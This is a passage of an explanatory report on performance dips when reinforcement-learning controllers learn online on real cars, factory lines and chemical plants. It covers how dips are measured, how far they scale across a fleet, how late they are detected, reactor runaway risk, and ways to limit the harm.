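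The formula Wang and colleagues use is open to this error because it compares the single worst return during fine-tuning with an estimate of the starting policy's usual performance. In HalfCheetah, where a return covers 1,000 steps, half a million steps of fine-tuning produce 500 returns, any of which could be low by chance. Noise is unlikely to explain averages that fall to near-random performance, but it could account for much of a reported 10% loss.

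If the learner has run for 100 days, an engineer can compare its worst day with the worst of 100 logged days under the old control in similar weather. Only the difference between the two is evidence of a dip.

Noise can also make a recovery look complete too early. Suppose the controller's true performance is stuck at 95 and the daily standard deviation is again 5. It has about a 16% chance of reaching 100 on any one day, so the chance of at least one apparent recovery in ten days is above 80%. Requiring three days in a row at 100 or above cuts this to about 3%. The definition based on the first checkpoint back at the starting level has no such safeguard, so some of the 24 recovery times may be too short.

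The baseline can be wrong for the same reason. Su and colleagues choose among saved policies by keeping the one that scores best, with about ten candidates in Hopper. This is a sensible way to pick a policy, but luck probably inflates the winning score. With ten equally good policies, it would be too high by about one and a half standard deviations on average. Anyone who then uses that score as the baseline will see a dip once later scores are less lucky, even if the policy is no worse. Scoring the chosen policy again with fresh data removes the bias.

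Some dips don't show up in the evaluation scores. Su and colleagues evaluated their policies every 5,000 steps. At one decision every five minutes, that is more than 17 days, long enough for a dip to begin and end between two evaluations. They also describe how SAC is usually evaluated, which is to switch off its random choices and score only the action it rates highest. This is a fair test of the policy, but it makes performance during learning look better than it is, because the wards are also subject to the random choices. On a real system, the measurements should cover every action the controller took.

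### Baselines near zero

Relative depth depends on where the reward scale has its zero, and in most control problems that zero is arbitrary. The hospital's return fell by 40 points at worst. Adding a constant to every day's reward would change the relative depth of that drop without changing anything about the heating.

| Constant added each day | Baseline return | Worst return | Relative depth |
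|---|---|---|---|
| +900 | 1,000 | 960 | −4% |
| 0 | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| −99 | 1 | −39 | −4,000% |
| −300 | −200 | −240 | +20% |

The last row is the most dangerous because the formula makes the dip look like an improvement. It is also realistic, since a heating controller's reward may consist entirely of penalties, such as those for energy used and degrees of discomfort, and so always be negative. Dividing by the baseline's absolute value would correct the direction but would not fix the third row.

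Researchers deal with this by rescaling returns to a standard score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (reference return − random return)

Random actions then score 0 and a chosen reference policy scores 100. This works only if the reference policy is clearly better than random. Su and colleagues use SAC after 1.5 million steps as the reference, and in one of their kitchen tasks it hardly learned anything. Its score there is 100 by definition, with a standard error of 111. Other policies in the same task score as high as 950, so a drop of 50 points would mean very little. Papers also use different references, so a 20-point loss in one is not comparable with a 20-point loss in another.

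A hospital cannot run its heating at random to set a zero point for the reward. It can instead report the fall in physical units, such as degrees below target or kilowatt-hours wasted, or divide it by the normal day-to-day variation under the old control. If that variation has a standard deviation of 5 points, the hospital's fall of 40 points is eight standard deviations, and adding a constant to the reward does not change this result.

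## What a dip can do on the road

Hospital staff have some hours to notice a cold ward and respond, but a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 m every second. Suppose the car is in the middle of its lane, with 0.85 m to spare on each side, and a bad update makes it steer 3 degrees off course. It leaves the lane after about 1.2 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the policy has made only twelve by then, so the learner has practically no chance to correct the error before it causes a collision.

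No one can undo the result, either. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the head of onboard software at Waymo, which runs a driverless ride service, says AI in the physical world has no refresh button: "You have to deal with the consequences of it." He was talking about AI errors in general, but errors made during learning have the same consequences.

Some dangers are hard to learn about without causing an accident. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck until the last moment. An ordinary learning algorithm lost 10 points of reward for each collision, so it could discover the danger only by hitting the pedestrian. It collided in its first encounters with the pedestrian and still did so after extended training.

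Other road users also react to what the car does, for example by braking or swerving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replaying recorded traffic as an inadequate test because the recorded cars don't react to the tested car. If a learning car stops for no reason, the driver behind may avoid it and hit someone else, and the learning car's record would show no collision. Recordings of competent driving contain few such reactions, so the value function has little basis for predicting them.

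A policy's crash rate can depend heavily on how other cars behave. Hu and colleagues tested a SAC policy on 100 recorded traffic scenes that it had not trained on. It collided in 21% of them when the surrounding cars followed the recordings, and in 44% when the researchers made those cars take more risks, such as cutting in suddenly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies treat surrounding vehicles and pedestrians as part of the learner's environment. This simplifies the mathematics, but on a real road that environment includes people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. A cyclist in the next lane has no say in the matter, unlike a passenger, who can decline to ride in a car that is still learning.

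Finally, one policy may control many cars. Tesla's *The Future of Transport* describes a fleet of over six million vehicles that supplies driving data to the company, which sends out software updates over the air. If an update contains a faulty policy, all the cars that run it are liable to make the same mistake from the day they receive it, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times.

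### Real vehicles that learned while driving

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes its experiment as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous car. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy weighing 500 kg, drove on 250 m of private road. The reward was the distance it travelled before the safety driver took control, and an attempt also ended if the speed exceeded 10 km/h. The network started from random weights, although the researchers had chosen the algorithm's settings in a simulator.

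The best version used a compressed camera image and learned to drive the whole 250 m in 11 attempts and 15 minutes. A version that used the raw image took 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and its test drive still required one takeover.

The car drove badly while it was learning. The better version covered 195.5 m in 11 attempts, or about 18 m per attempt. This was slightly worse than the 22.7 m between takeovers that the car managed when the researchers had it drive straight ahead at a constant speed. The learning car did worse partly because the researchers added random noise to its actions so that it would explore. They had to tune this noise with the safety driver in mind, since larger random movements let the car explore more but are harder for a person to anticipate.

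Pretrained policies in some of Wang and colleagues' simulations fell to near-random performance. The Twizy shows what that would mean in a car, although its case was not strictly a performance dip because it had no earlier policy to fall below. Under random actions, it needed 34 takeovers in 250 m, or one every 7.35 m. At 10 km/h, that is one every 2.6 seconds, which a safety driver managed. At 50 km/h, takeovers at the same spacing would come about every half second, and the car would have 25 times as much kinetic energy in a crash.

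When another driver wanted to use the road, Kendall and colleagues could end the attempt and restore the model from before it began. This early form of rollback kept the interruption from counting as a driving error, but it also meant that the car learned nothing about traffic.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, went further and trained a research vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, bicycles and cars. A human supervisor could take over at any time with the steering wheel or pedals. Instead of using an ordinary reward, the algorithm assigned a value of 1 to the human's action at each takeover and −1 to the action it replaced. These values then spread to other situations in the usual way. The takeovers therefore both protected people and trained the policy.

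| Steps | Time at ten decisions a second | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10,000 | first 17 minutes | Close to random, with frequent takeovers |
| 10,000–40,000 | to 1 h 7 min | Fewer takeovers; drives straight, but at an unsteady speed |
| About 50,000 | 1 h 23 min | Takeovers rise sharply as pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles come in |
| 60,000 | 1 h 40 min | Takeovers fall again |
| 80,000 | 2 h 13 min | Completes the route unaided |

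The times in the table come from the step counts. The researchers put all 100,000 steps at about two hours, somewhat less than the roughly 2.8 hours they would take at ten decisions a second.

The poor start is unsurprising for an untrained network. The rise in takeovers at about 50,000 steps is more relevant to a company that already has a working policy. The vehicle had been improving for over an hour when harder traffic made its driving worse for perhaps a quarter of an hour. An operator who had relaxed supervision because takeovers were becoming rare would have done so just before they became more frequent again.

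The campus results include how often the supervisor took over, but not the number of collisions or near misses. A simulated version of the experiment does include a safety cost, based mainly on collisions. It averaged 32 over 50,000 training steps with a human supervisor, compared with 23 when a human did all the driving for the same number of steps. SAC, learning without supervision, averaged about 400 per 50,000 steps over a run of a million. Supervision evidently prevented most of the harm, but not all of it, and the human had to supply about 30% of the actions. The later section on containing harm discusses how reliably people can keep this up in a real car.

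The same group later developed a method that starts from a pretrained policy and adds a safety filter. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in simulation and on a real vehicle, and the simulation and vehicle results support different conclusions.

A policy got worse in the simulated part of the study. The researchers had pretrained it on drives by a conventional controller, then let it learn for a million steps on road layouts it had not seen. They ran each learning method five times. In the table, a trip is safe if the vehicle reaches its destination without a collision or other safety violation while the filter is off.

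| Policy in simulation | Return | Safe trips | Actions corrected when the filter is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 350.0 | 100% | not reported |
| Pretrained policy, before online learning | 309.1 | 70% | 3.3% |
| After online learning with the full method | 352.3 | 100% | 0.7% |
| After online learning with a simpler method, Flow-Q-only | 278.2 | 42% | 37.1% |

With the simpler method, the return ended only 10% below its starting level, but safe trips fell from 70% to 42%, and the share of actions the filter had to correct rose from one in thirty to more than one in three. With a good filter, passengers might notice little change in the driving even as the policy gets worse, so an operator should record how often the filter intervenes.

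The table also shows why the choice of baseline matters. The full method improved greatly on the pretrained policy, but it beat the conventional controller by only 2.3 points, about as much as its results varied between runs. Replacing that controller with the pretrained policy would cause an initial 12% loss, and a million steps of successful learning would do little more than recover it.

In the real-world tests, a human drove 24 demonstrations around an obstacle, and the vehicle then learned online on two other obstacle layouts while the filter checked its actions. On a layout where an obstacle blocked one of the demonstrated routes, the filter corrected 4.3% of the pretrained policy's decisions and 0.7% of the final policy's. At ten decisions a second, the average time between corrections rose from 2.3 seconds to 15 seconds.

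On a third layout, not used in training, the learned policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the conventional controller in 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The conventional controller also hit an obstacle there, even though it has the same kind of safety check as the filter, so a filter of this type does not rule out collisions. The real tests were obstacle courses, so they provide little evidence of how the method would cope with the pedestrians and cyclists on the Tianjin campus.

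Hu and colleagues tested a change of route, but only in simulation. After 1,000 practice drives on one route, they switched the learners to another with unfamiliar roads and new kinds of vehicle. Success rates dropped, while collisions and red-light violations increased. The drop was much smaller with their own method, which hands control to an expert when it predicts danger. However, the expert was a policy already trained on the new route, which a company sending its cars somewhere new would not have. Their real-world test used an indoor robot that moved at about 0.4 m/s, slower than walking pace.

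### What commercial driving systems do

Commercial cars appear not to learn this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the policy can make mistakes without hurting anyone. Road data enter the process more slowly. Software called the Critic searches driving records for poor behaviour, engineers produce better alternatives as training data, and Waymo tests the retrained policy in simulation. The company puts the new version on the road only after its safety process confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk".

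Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, expands to a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. Waymo's August 2026 account describes the same cycle of finding problems, retraining and validating. In this process, a car never updates its own policy while carrying passengers.

Tesla is less explicit. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls speed while a human driver remains responsible. EV Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release Notes* (2026), an unofficial copy of the company's notes, lists an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage of training" in version 14.3.2. Tesla apparently does this training before it issues a numbered release. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European approval, describes test drives by an engineering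 fleet and over 230,000 tests of particular situations, such as roundabouts and crosswalks, on fixed routes in six cities. This also suggests that Tesla releases a finished product, although it does not state that individual cars never learn.

Hu and colleagues describe the same practice across the field, where developers treat a trained policy as finished and update it only by retraining offline. So the supervised experiments above are closer to what would happen if a company let its cars learn on the road, and they do not show what happens in commercial cars today.

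A fixed release can still be worse than the one before, and Waymo maintains that no amount of simulation can reproduce everything its cars meet in real traffic. A policy that learns online may recover from a dip by itself, but a bad fixed release stays bad until the company replaces it.

### An example with 1,000 cars

The following figures are assumptions chosen to show how the risk grows with the number of cars. A company's driving policy normally crashes once per 500,000 km. The company then lets it learn online, and a dip multiplies the crash rate by 20 for 20 minutes while the car drives at 50 km/h.

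Twenty minutes is a plausible length for the dip. The median recovery time in the 24 simulated runs described earlier was 12,000 steps, which takes 20 minutes at ten decisions a second, and the Tianjin vehicle needed a similar time to adapt to harder traffic. The factor of 20 is only a guess, because none of the experiments on real vehicles measured a crash rate.

In 20 minutes the car travels 16.7 km. The expected number of extra crashes is

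extra crashes = distance × (20 − 1) / 500,000 = 16.7 × 19 / 500,000 ≈ 0.0006

This risk is small for one car. If 1,000 cars share the policy and are all on the road when the dip begins, the total risk is 1,000 times as large.

| | One car | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the dip | 16.7 km | 16,700 km |
| Expected crashes at the normal rate | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| Expected crashes during the dip | 0.0007 | 0.67 |
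| Extra crashes | 0.0006 | 0.63 |
| Chance of at least one crash | 0.07% | 49% |

An experiment that would probably cause no crash in one car has an even chance of causing one across the fleet. Whether later improvements could justify that risk depends on how large and how certain they are, which a later section discusses.

If the 1,000 cars had separate policies that dipped on different days, the expected number of crashes would be the same, but the company could stop after the first few cars had gone wrong. With a shared policy, all the cars are already in the dip when the first warning arrives.

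A learner shared across a fleet might also recover from a dip much sooner than a single car, because a thousand cars making ten decisions a second collect 12,000 steps of experience in little more than a second. This would help only if the company could train on the data and send out a better policy equally fast. Otherwise, the length of the dip depends on how long the company takes to notice it and respond.

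That delay matters even when the deterioration is mild. If a new release doubles the crash rate and the 1,000 cars drive for eight hours before anyone withdraws it, they cover 400,000 km, and the expected number of extra crashes is 400,000/500,000 = 0.8. This is more than in the 20-minute dip, even though the crash rate only doubles.

### Why crash counts come too late

Crashes are too rare to reveal such a dip in time. During the 20 minutes, the crash rate is one per 25,000 km, but the fleet covers only 16,700 km, so there is about a 51% chance that no car crashes. The company might then conclude that nothing was wrong.

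To show from crash counts alone that the rate is no worse than the baseline takes far more driving. If the rate were exactly one per 500,000 km, the chance of a crash-free distance D would be

P(no crash) = e^(−D/500,000)

This falls to 5% when D is about 1.5 million km. The company would have to drive that far without a crash before it could say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than normal. The whole dip covers about a ninetieth of that distance. At 50 km/h, a single car would need more than three years of driving day and night to cover the full distance, and the fleet of 1,000 would need 30 hours.

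Tesla reports over 793,000 miles (about 1.28 million km) of supervised driving by its engineering fleet in eight European countries, with no collisions due to the system's performance. By the same calculation, this rules out a rate higher than about one crash per 426,000 km. Even this much driving would fall slightly short of demonstrating the baseline assumed here.

A much larger fleet gathers the evidence faster. Tesla owners drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025, or almost 9 million km a day. At that rate, 1.5 million km takes about four hours. But a fleet that large is unsuitable for testing a doubtful policy, because its speed comes from exposing many people to the risk.

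Takeovers and near misses are more useful warnings than crashes because they happen much more often. Suppose the 1,000 cars normally have one takeover per 100 km, and the dip multiplies takeovers by 20 as well. The fleet covers 833 km in one minute, so the company would see about 167 takeovers in that minute instead of the usual 8 or so. If takeovers doubled along with crashes, even the release that only doubles the crash rate would stand out within ten minutes, with about 167 takeovers instead of 83.

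A single car gives a weaker signal. It would average 3.3 takeovers during the 20-minute dip, compared with 0.17 normally. The chance of three or more takeovers is less than 1 in 1,000 at the normal rate, but even during the dip it is only about 65%.

But near misses do not necessarily change in proportion to crashes. In Tesla's North American data, cars using its system had 74–84% fewer automatic emergency braking events than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road, but only 40–69% fewer major collisions. Estimating the crash rate from emergency braking would have made the system look safer than it was. A sudden rise in near misses is a good reason to stop the learning, but a low count does not prove that the crash rate is normal.

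The comparison must also account for driving conditions. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures do not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. If an update goes out on a dry Sunday morning, takeovers may stay low because the roads are empty, and the dip would show up on Monday in the rain. The company should compare the new policy with the old one on similar roads at similar hours, ideally with some cars running the old policy at the same time.

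Driverless cars have no one on board to take over, so the company needs other signs of a dip, such as hard braking or unusually small gaps to other vehicles. Waymo's cars have a separate safety system that checks every path the driving policy proposes and can block dangerous ones. The number of blocked paths would be a natural warning sign that a new policy is worse, much like the filter corrections in the 2026 experiment.

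## What a dip can do in a factory or plant

A factory can make bad parts for hours before anybody notices, whereas a car that steers badly leaves its lane within seconds. The harm is usually milder than in a car, at least at first. Most dips would begin by costing money through scrap, off-specification product, wasted energy or a stopped line. Some would also damage equipment, for instance if a robot drove its tool into a fixture. The worst could injure people, because robots work near staff and some chemical processes can catch fire or explode.

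*Model-Guided Local Bayesian Optimization for Tuning of Interpretable Controllers in Injection Molding* (2026) presents a tuning method for machines that force molten plastic into a mould. The method is designed to need as few trials as possible, because trying new settings produces scrap and risks damaging the machine.

Wear is easier to overlook than a collision, because a reward based on quality and energy doesn't measure it. Suppose an operator moves a valve every 15 minutes and a learning controller moves it every minute. Over 35 days, the valve makes 50,400 movements instead of 3,360, and the return could stay high until the valve sticks.

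### From lost product to injury

Wasted product can warn of a safety hazard when the same variable affects both quality and safety, as temperature does in many reactors. A batch that runs slightly too hot may only miss its specification, but one that runs much hotter may burst the vessel.

The European Commission Joint Research Centre's review of US accidents, *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, describes a runaway reaction at a plant that had left several temperature control problems unresolved. Managers had also switched from adding ingredients gradually to loading them all at once, which is less safe, without following the procedures for such a change. The rupture disks, which burst to relieve pressure, were too small for either of the two runaway reactions that the company could have foreseen.

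That accident did not involve machine learning, but a learning controller could make the same neglect more likely. Staff who expect poor control in the first weeks may blame a temperature excursion on the dip and not investigate it.

Stoppages can also endanger people, because someone has to go to the machine and clear the fault. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), Kim, Nguyen and colleagues describe running two robot arms without a fence on a live production line for electric motors. The robots inserted and soldered cables, a task they had learned by imitating people. The paper lists risky exploratory motions as one of the burdens that learning methods place on factory engineers.

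A worker came to load or remove material every 12 to 15 minutes, more than 20 times in a run of 5 hours 10 minutes, and also dealt with machine faults. A sensor monitored the area, and the robots slowed or stopped when anyone came close. If a dip made such a robot jam twice as often, workers would have to reach into its workspace more often when its movements were least predictable. A later section covers the requirements of machinery law for such workspaces.

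### Why production dips come to light late

Product quality is often slow to measure. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a controller on a modelled chemical reactor, where concentration is slow to measure, so the controller relies on the temperatures of the reactor and its cooling jacket. In laser welding, measuring the depth of a weld can take a lot of manual work afterwards, so Masinelli, Rajani and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Reconfigurable Hardware*, rewarded their controller for the amount of light the weld reflected instead.

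A measurement used as a substitute for product quality can stay normal while the product gets worse. The sensor may also give a wrong reading. *Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control* (2025) gives an example from injection moulding in which lowering the pressure looks right from the data, but the sensor actually needs cleaning. A controller that lowered the pressure would bring the reading back to normal but might spoil parts that had been good.

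Late results can also cause the controller to learn the wrong behaviour. With a discount factor γ of 0.98 and one decision a minute, a laboratory result that arrives four hours after an action counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate reward (0.98²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.008), while an energy saving counts almost in full. Unless engineers credit each result to the actions that made the part, the controller is likely to save energy in ways that lower quality. The policy may also have changed several times in those four hours, so the plant needs a record of which version was running when each part was made.

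Stocks of parts between stations add to the delay in finding bad ones. Manufacturers keep these stocks so that a short stoppage at one station does not halt the next. If 2,400 parts are waiting between the learning station and inspection, and the line processes them in order at 600 an hour, a bad part takes four hours to reach an inspector.

Some faults pass the first check and cause problems at a later station. On the motor line, the system twice treated a cable as fully inserted when it was not, and the cables came loose only in later handling. Two failures in 324 operations is a success rate of 99.4%, but each motor has three cables, so if the failures were on different motors, they affected 1.9% of the 108 motors. A dip in the success rate per cable would likewise affect a larger share of motors than of cables. If the rate fell to 95%, only about 86% of motors would have three good connections.

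### What the delay costs

The figures in this example are assumptions. A line makes 600 parts an hour, each worth €40, and a dip raises scrap from 2% to 12%. The extra cost is

600 × €40 × (0.12 − 0.02) = €2,400 an hour

If staff see the results immediately and restore the old policy after three hours, the dip costs €7,200. If every part first waits in the four-hour stock, they restore it after seven hours and the dip costs €16,800. The additional €9,600 comes from the 240 more bad parts than usual that are still in the stock when they restore the old policy. Neither total includes the cost of a stoppage further down the line.

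The change in scrap is large enough to detect much sooner. Suppose an inspector takes 50 parts, or five minutes' production, straight from the learning station and raises the alarm if four or more are bad. One such sample would catch the dip about 87% of the time, with about a 2% chance of a false alarm at the normal scrap rate. This works only if the test is quick, because sampling at the station avoids the time parts spend in stock but not the time a laboratory test takes.

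### The ENEOS Materials distillation column

Reinforcement learning has controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant since 2022. The plant, in Yokkaichi, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR when the project began in 2020 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Changes in the weather kept disturbing the column, and conventional automation could not correct for them, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

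The plant worked with Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems that had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Yokogawa (2022), the policy first learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked its decisions against live data and past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. They also asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions.

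The next phase lasted six months, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. Operators reviewed the policy's recommended settings and manually entered the ones they accepted. The policy controlled the valves directly only after that phase. It had to stay within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, remained active. Operators could switch it off and return to conventional control.

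The first period of direct control lasted 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that there was no manual takeover and no off-specification product. After about a year of use, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system had remained stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. It also reported that the system used 40% less steam than manual control, counting the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The ENEOS manager said in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

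The companies say they trained the policy on the simulator, and they describe no updates to it while it controlled the valves on the live plant. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* calls it a "self-learning AI control model", but the self-learning it describes took place in the simulator. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* says FKDPP can learn directly from operational data, but that describes the algorithm, not how the companies used it in Yokkaichi.

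Yokogawa's undated account says a new version, based partly on data from the first run, went into service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. This seems to conflict with the 2023 announcement, which lists as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after the shutdown. Staff who were building a further model said they could go straight back to the current one, so the plant was prepared for a new version that performed worse.

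So the case is good evidence for a careful introduction but offers almost none about dips in online learning. A learner that needed 12,000 steps to recover, the median in the simulated robot runs described earlier, would take 125 days at one decision every 15 minutes, so the whole 35-day test would have fallen within the dip. FKDPP might recover faster, since Chemical Processing reports that it can learn a robust policy in 30 trials, but each trial may contain many decisions.

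During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. These actions turned out well. But if a policy were learning on the running plant and changing every night, the same kind of call could be the first sign of a dip, and the person answering could not easily tell whether performance was getting worse.

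*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls for documentation of what a learner controlled, how it reached production, which safeguards it had and how its effects were measured. The ENEOS accounts are detailed on all of these except measurement. The reported steam saving comes from the companies' own comparison with earlier manual operation.

### Learning on real equipment

Other developers avoid training on live production. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) describes a scheduling policy in a factory that makes parts for lift doors. The researchers trained the policy only on historical records and allowed no exploration during deployment, to avoid disrupting the shop floor.

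A learner trained on recorded data can make far more mistakes than a factory could tolerate on a live machine. Pham, Kundroo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Laser Cutting Machine Parameter Optimization*, used records from a machine that cuts optical film for screens. The machine had tried about 50 focus settings on each lot of film. The learner could take up to 10,000 steps per lot on those records, or 900,000 over the 90 training lots. On the live machine, every step would have used up film. The learner chose almost entirely at random at first, and some settings produced no measurable line.

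Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed systems should keep learning because equipment ages and conditions change. Their two examples of success are a tool that suggests code to programmers and Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers. A bad code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, so these examples are weak evidence for continued learning in a plant where a bad action can ruin a batch.

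Masinelli and colleagues provide better evidence, although they tested their laser welder in a laboratory. Its controller learned from scratch on real stainless steel, using soft actor-critic (SAC) and updating its policy after each weld line. For the first 25 lines, it chose the laser power at random between 25 and 100 watts. On brushed steel, it needed about 200 lines to match the performance of the best constant power, and it ended up performing 6.8% better. On sandblasted steel, it overtook the best constant power within about 40 lines. The machine, algorithm and grade of steel were the same, so the surface finish alone apparently changed the recovery time by a factor of five.

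Each line took 0.8 seconds, so 200 lines amount to less than three minutes of welding. But if each line were the only weld on a €40 part, the machine would weld €8,000 worth of parts before it matched the old setting, though many of them might still pass inspection. Even a good policy would carry some risk if it kept exploring. The reflected light peaks just before the laser starts to bore a vapour-filled cavity into the metal, so the best power is right next to one that causes defects.

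The closest case to learning on a production line comes from the robot maker AgiBot. In The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), the company claims that its robots learned new skills in "tens of minutes" on a pilot line at Longcheer Technology and then completed every task. It gives no figures for failed parts or damage during those minutes. AGIBOT (2026) later reported 64,828 tasks at a Longcheer factory with 99.99% success, which implies about six failures. The success rate was measured during a six-day demonstration, so it doesn't show how the robots performed while learning.

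There is even less evidence from process plants. Patel (2026), of Saudi Aramco, reports in *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry* that a reinforcement learning system optimised a real unit for separating natural gas liquids. It learned the trade-off between production and energy use and how this changed with prices. The published abstract does not state whether the system learned while running the unit or what losses the learning caused. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) does state that learning continued while a fleet of robots worked on tasks such as restocking groceries, but it leaves safety-aware learning for future work.

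A particle accelerator in Switzerland shows how live learning can work when mistakes are easy to recover from. In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025), the learner received a large penalty whenever it caused an interlock condition, such as a sudden drop in the beam current. Resetting the machine usually took about 40 seconds. As with the hidden pedestrian in the driving simulation, the learner has to make the mistake once before the penalty has any effect, and in a chemical reactor that first mistake might destroy the equipment.

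### Reactor runaway

Many reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. A runaway begins when the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, so each rise in temperature causes a further rise.

A simplified example with assumed figures shows how sudden this can be. A reactor normally runs at 60 °C and produces 50 kW of heat, which doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature. Coolant at 53.3 °C removes 7.5 kW for each degree the reactor is hotter than the coolant.

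| Reactor temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 50 kW | 50 kW | Stays at 60 °C |
| 70 °C | 100 kW | 125 kW | Cools back towards 60 °C |
| 80 °C | 200 kW | 200 kW | Balanced, but any further rise starts a runaway |
| 90 °C | 400 kW | 275 kW | Heats up faster and faster |

If a controller has explored temperatures only up to 79 °C and the reactor has recovered every time, its data contain no sign that the reactor might not recover from 81 °C.

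Now suppose the controller reduces the cooling to save energy. With a 20% cut, the point of no return falls from 80 °C to 70 °C, but the change might look like a success because the reactor still settles, at about 66 °C. With a 21% cut, the reactor can't settle at any temperature, and it runs away without any further disturbance. A real reaction would slow down as it used up its ingredients, but possibly too late to save the vessel.

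Kummer's *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering* presents recent work on this problem, including his 2026 study with Fricz and others on agents that take runaway into account. The approach relies on runaway criteria, calculations that indicate when a reactor is heading for a runaway. The learner can then receive a penalty for approaching a runaway, so it can learn without an accident.

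Kummer also asks how large the penalty should be. Suppose an action saves €100 and the penalty for a runaway is equivalent to €1 million. The learner will still prefer the action if it estimates the chance of a runaway at less than 1 in 10,000, and a learner that has never experienced one may well make such a low estimate. Penalising the approach to a runaway gives the learner feedback far more often, but too large a penalty could keep the reactor so cool that it makes little product. The right balance depends on the process. With only a strip of film at stake, the film-cutting study could reasonably set a penalty of 200 points for a failed focus setting and a reward of up to about 250 for the best one. A gamble between the two would gain points on average if it succeeded more than 44% of the time.

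For now, this research depends heavily on simulation. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that chemical plants typically cannot supply enough experimental data for training, and that detailed models can be too slow to use instead. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) also uses a simulated reactor to test its method for correcting a policy's actions, which a later section explains. Kummer lists a laboratory pilot plant as future work.

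A simulator can teach a controller to avoid a runaway only if it correctly models the conditions that cause one. Suppose the simulator for the reactor above assumes a clean cooling jacket, and the controller learns that it can safely reduce the cooling by 18%. If deposits have already reduced the real reactor's cooling by 5%, the combined reduction is 22%, which is enough to cause a runaway.

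## How to make the dip smaller

A dip does the least harm in a simulator or on logged data, so an engineer's first step is to do as much of the learning there as possible. In the later steps, the engineer decides how the controller starts on the real machine, how much of the work it does, and how much each update can change it. Most of the evidence for these later steps comes from simulated robots.

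### Learning off the real system

In a simulator, the learner can make mistakes without harming real equipment. The ENEOS policy learned this way before it controlled any valves. But a simulator takes work to build, and it may model the real system incorrectly. In the reactor example, the simulator assumed a clean cooling jacket, so the controller learned to cut the cooling by 18%, more than a slightly fouled reactor could withstand.

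One remedy is to vary the uncertain settings during training, so that the policy has to work across the whole range. Suppose deposits may block up to 10% of the reactor's cooling, and the total reduction in cooling must not exceed 20%. The controller can then cut the cooling by at most 11%, because 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80. This protects the plant against the deposits but gives up more than a third of the 18% cut. It also doesn't protect against faults that nobody thought to include in the training.

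Logs come from the real machine, but they record only what the old controller did. A policy that imitates them stays in familiar situations and usually cannot do better than the controller it copies. Offline reinforcement learning can outperform that controller, but it has to estimate the results of actions that rarely appear in the logs. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy trained this way "can perform arbitrarily poorly" in the real environment.

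Testing the policy on the logs cannot establish how it will perform. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates one policy's return from recordings of another, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its results as often high-variance or biased. Bozkurt and colleagues consider it too unreliable to decide which policy to deploy. Rehearsing the fine-tuning may not predict the real run either. In Bozkurt and colleagues' simulated swimming task, policies with the same algorithm and settings could improve, stall or get worse depending on the random initial state.

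One method pretrains several policies and switches between them on the real system. After each trial, it updates the policy in use, measures its performance, and forecasts its future performance from the recent trend. It then runs the policy with the highest optimistic forecast. This method found better policies than committing to one from the start.

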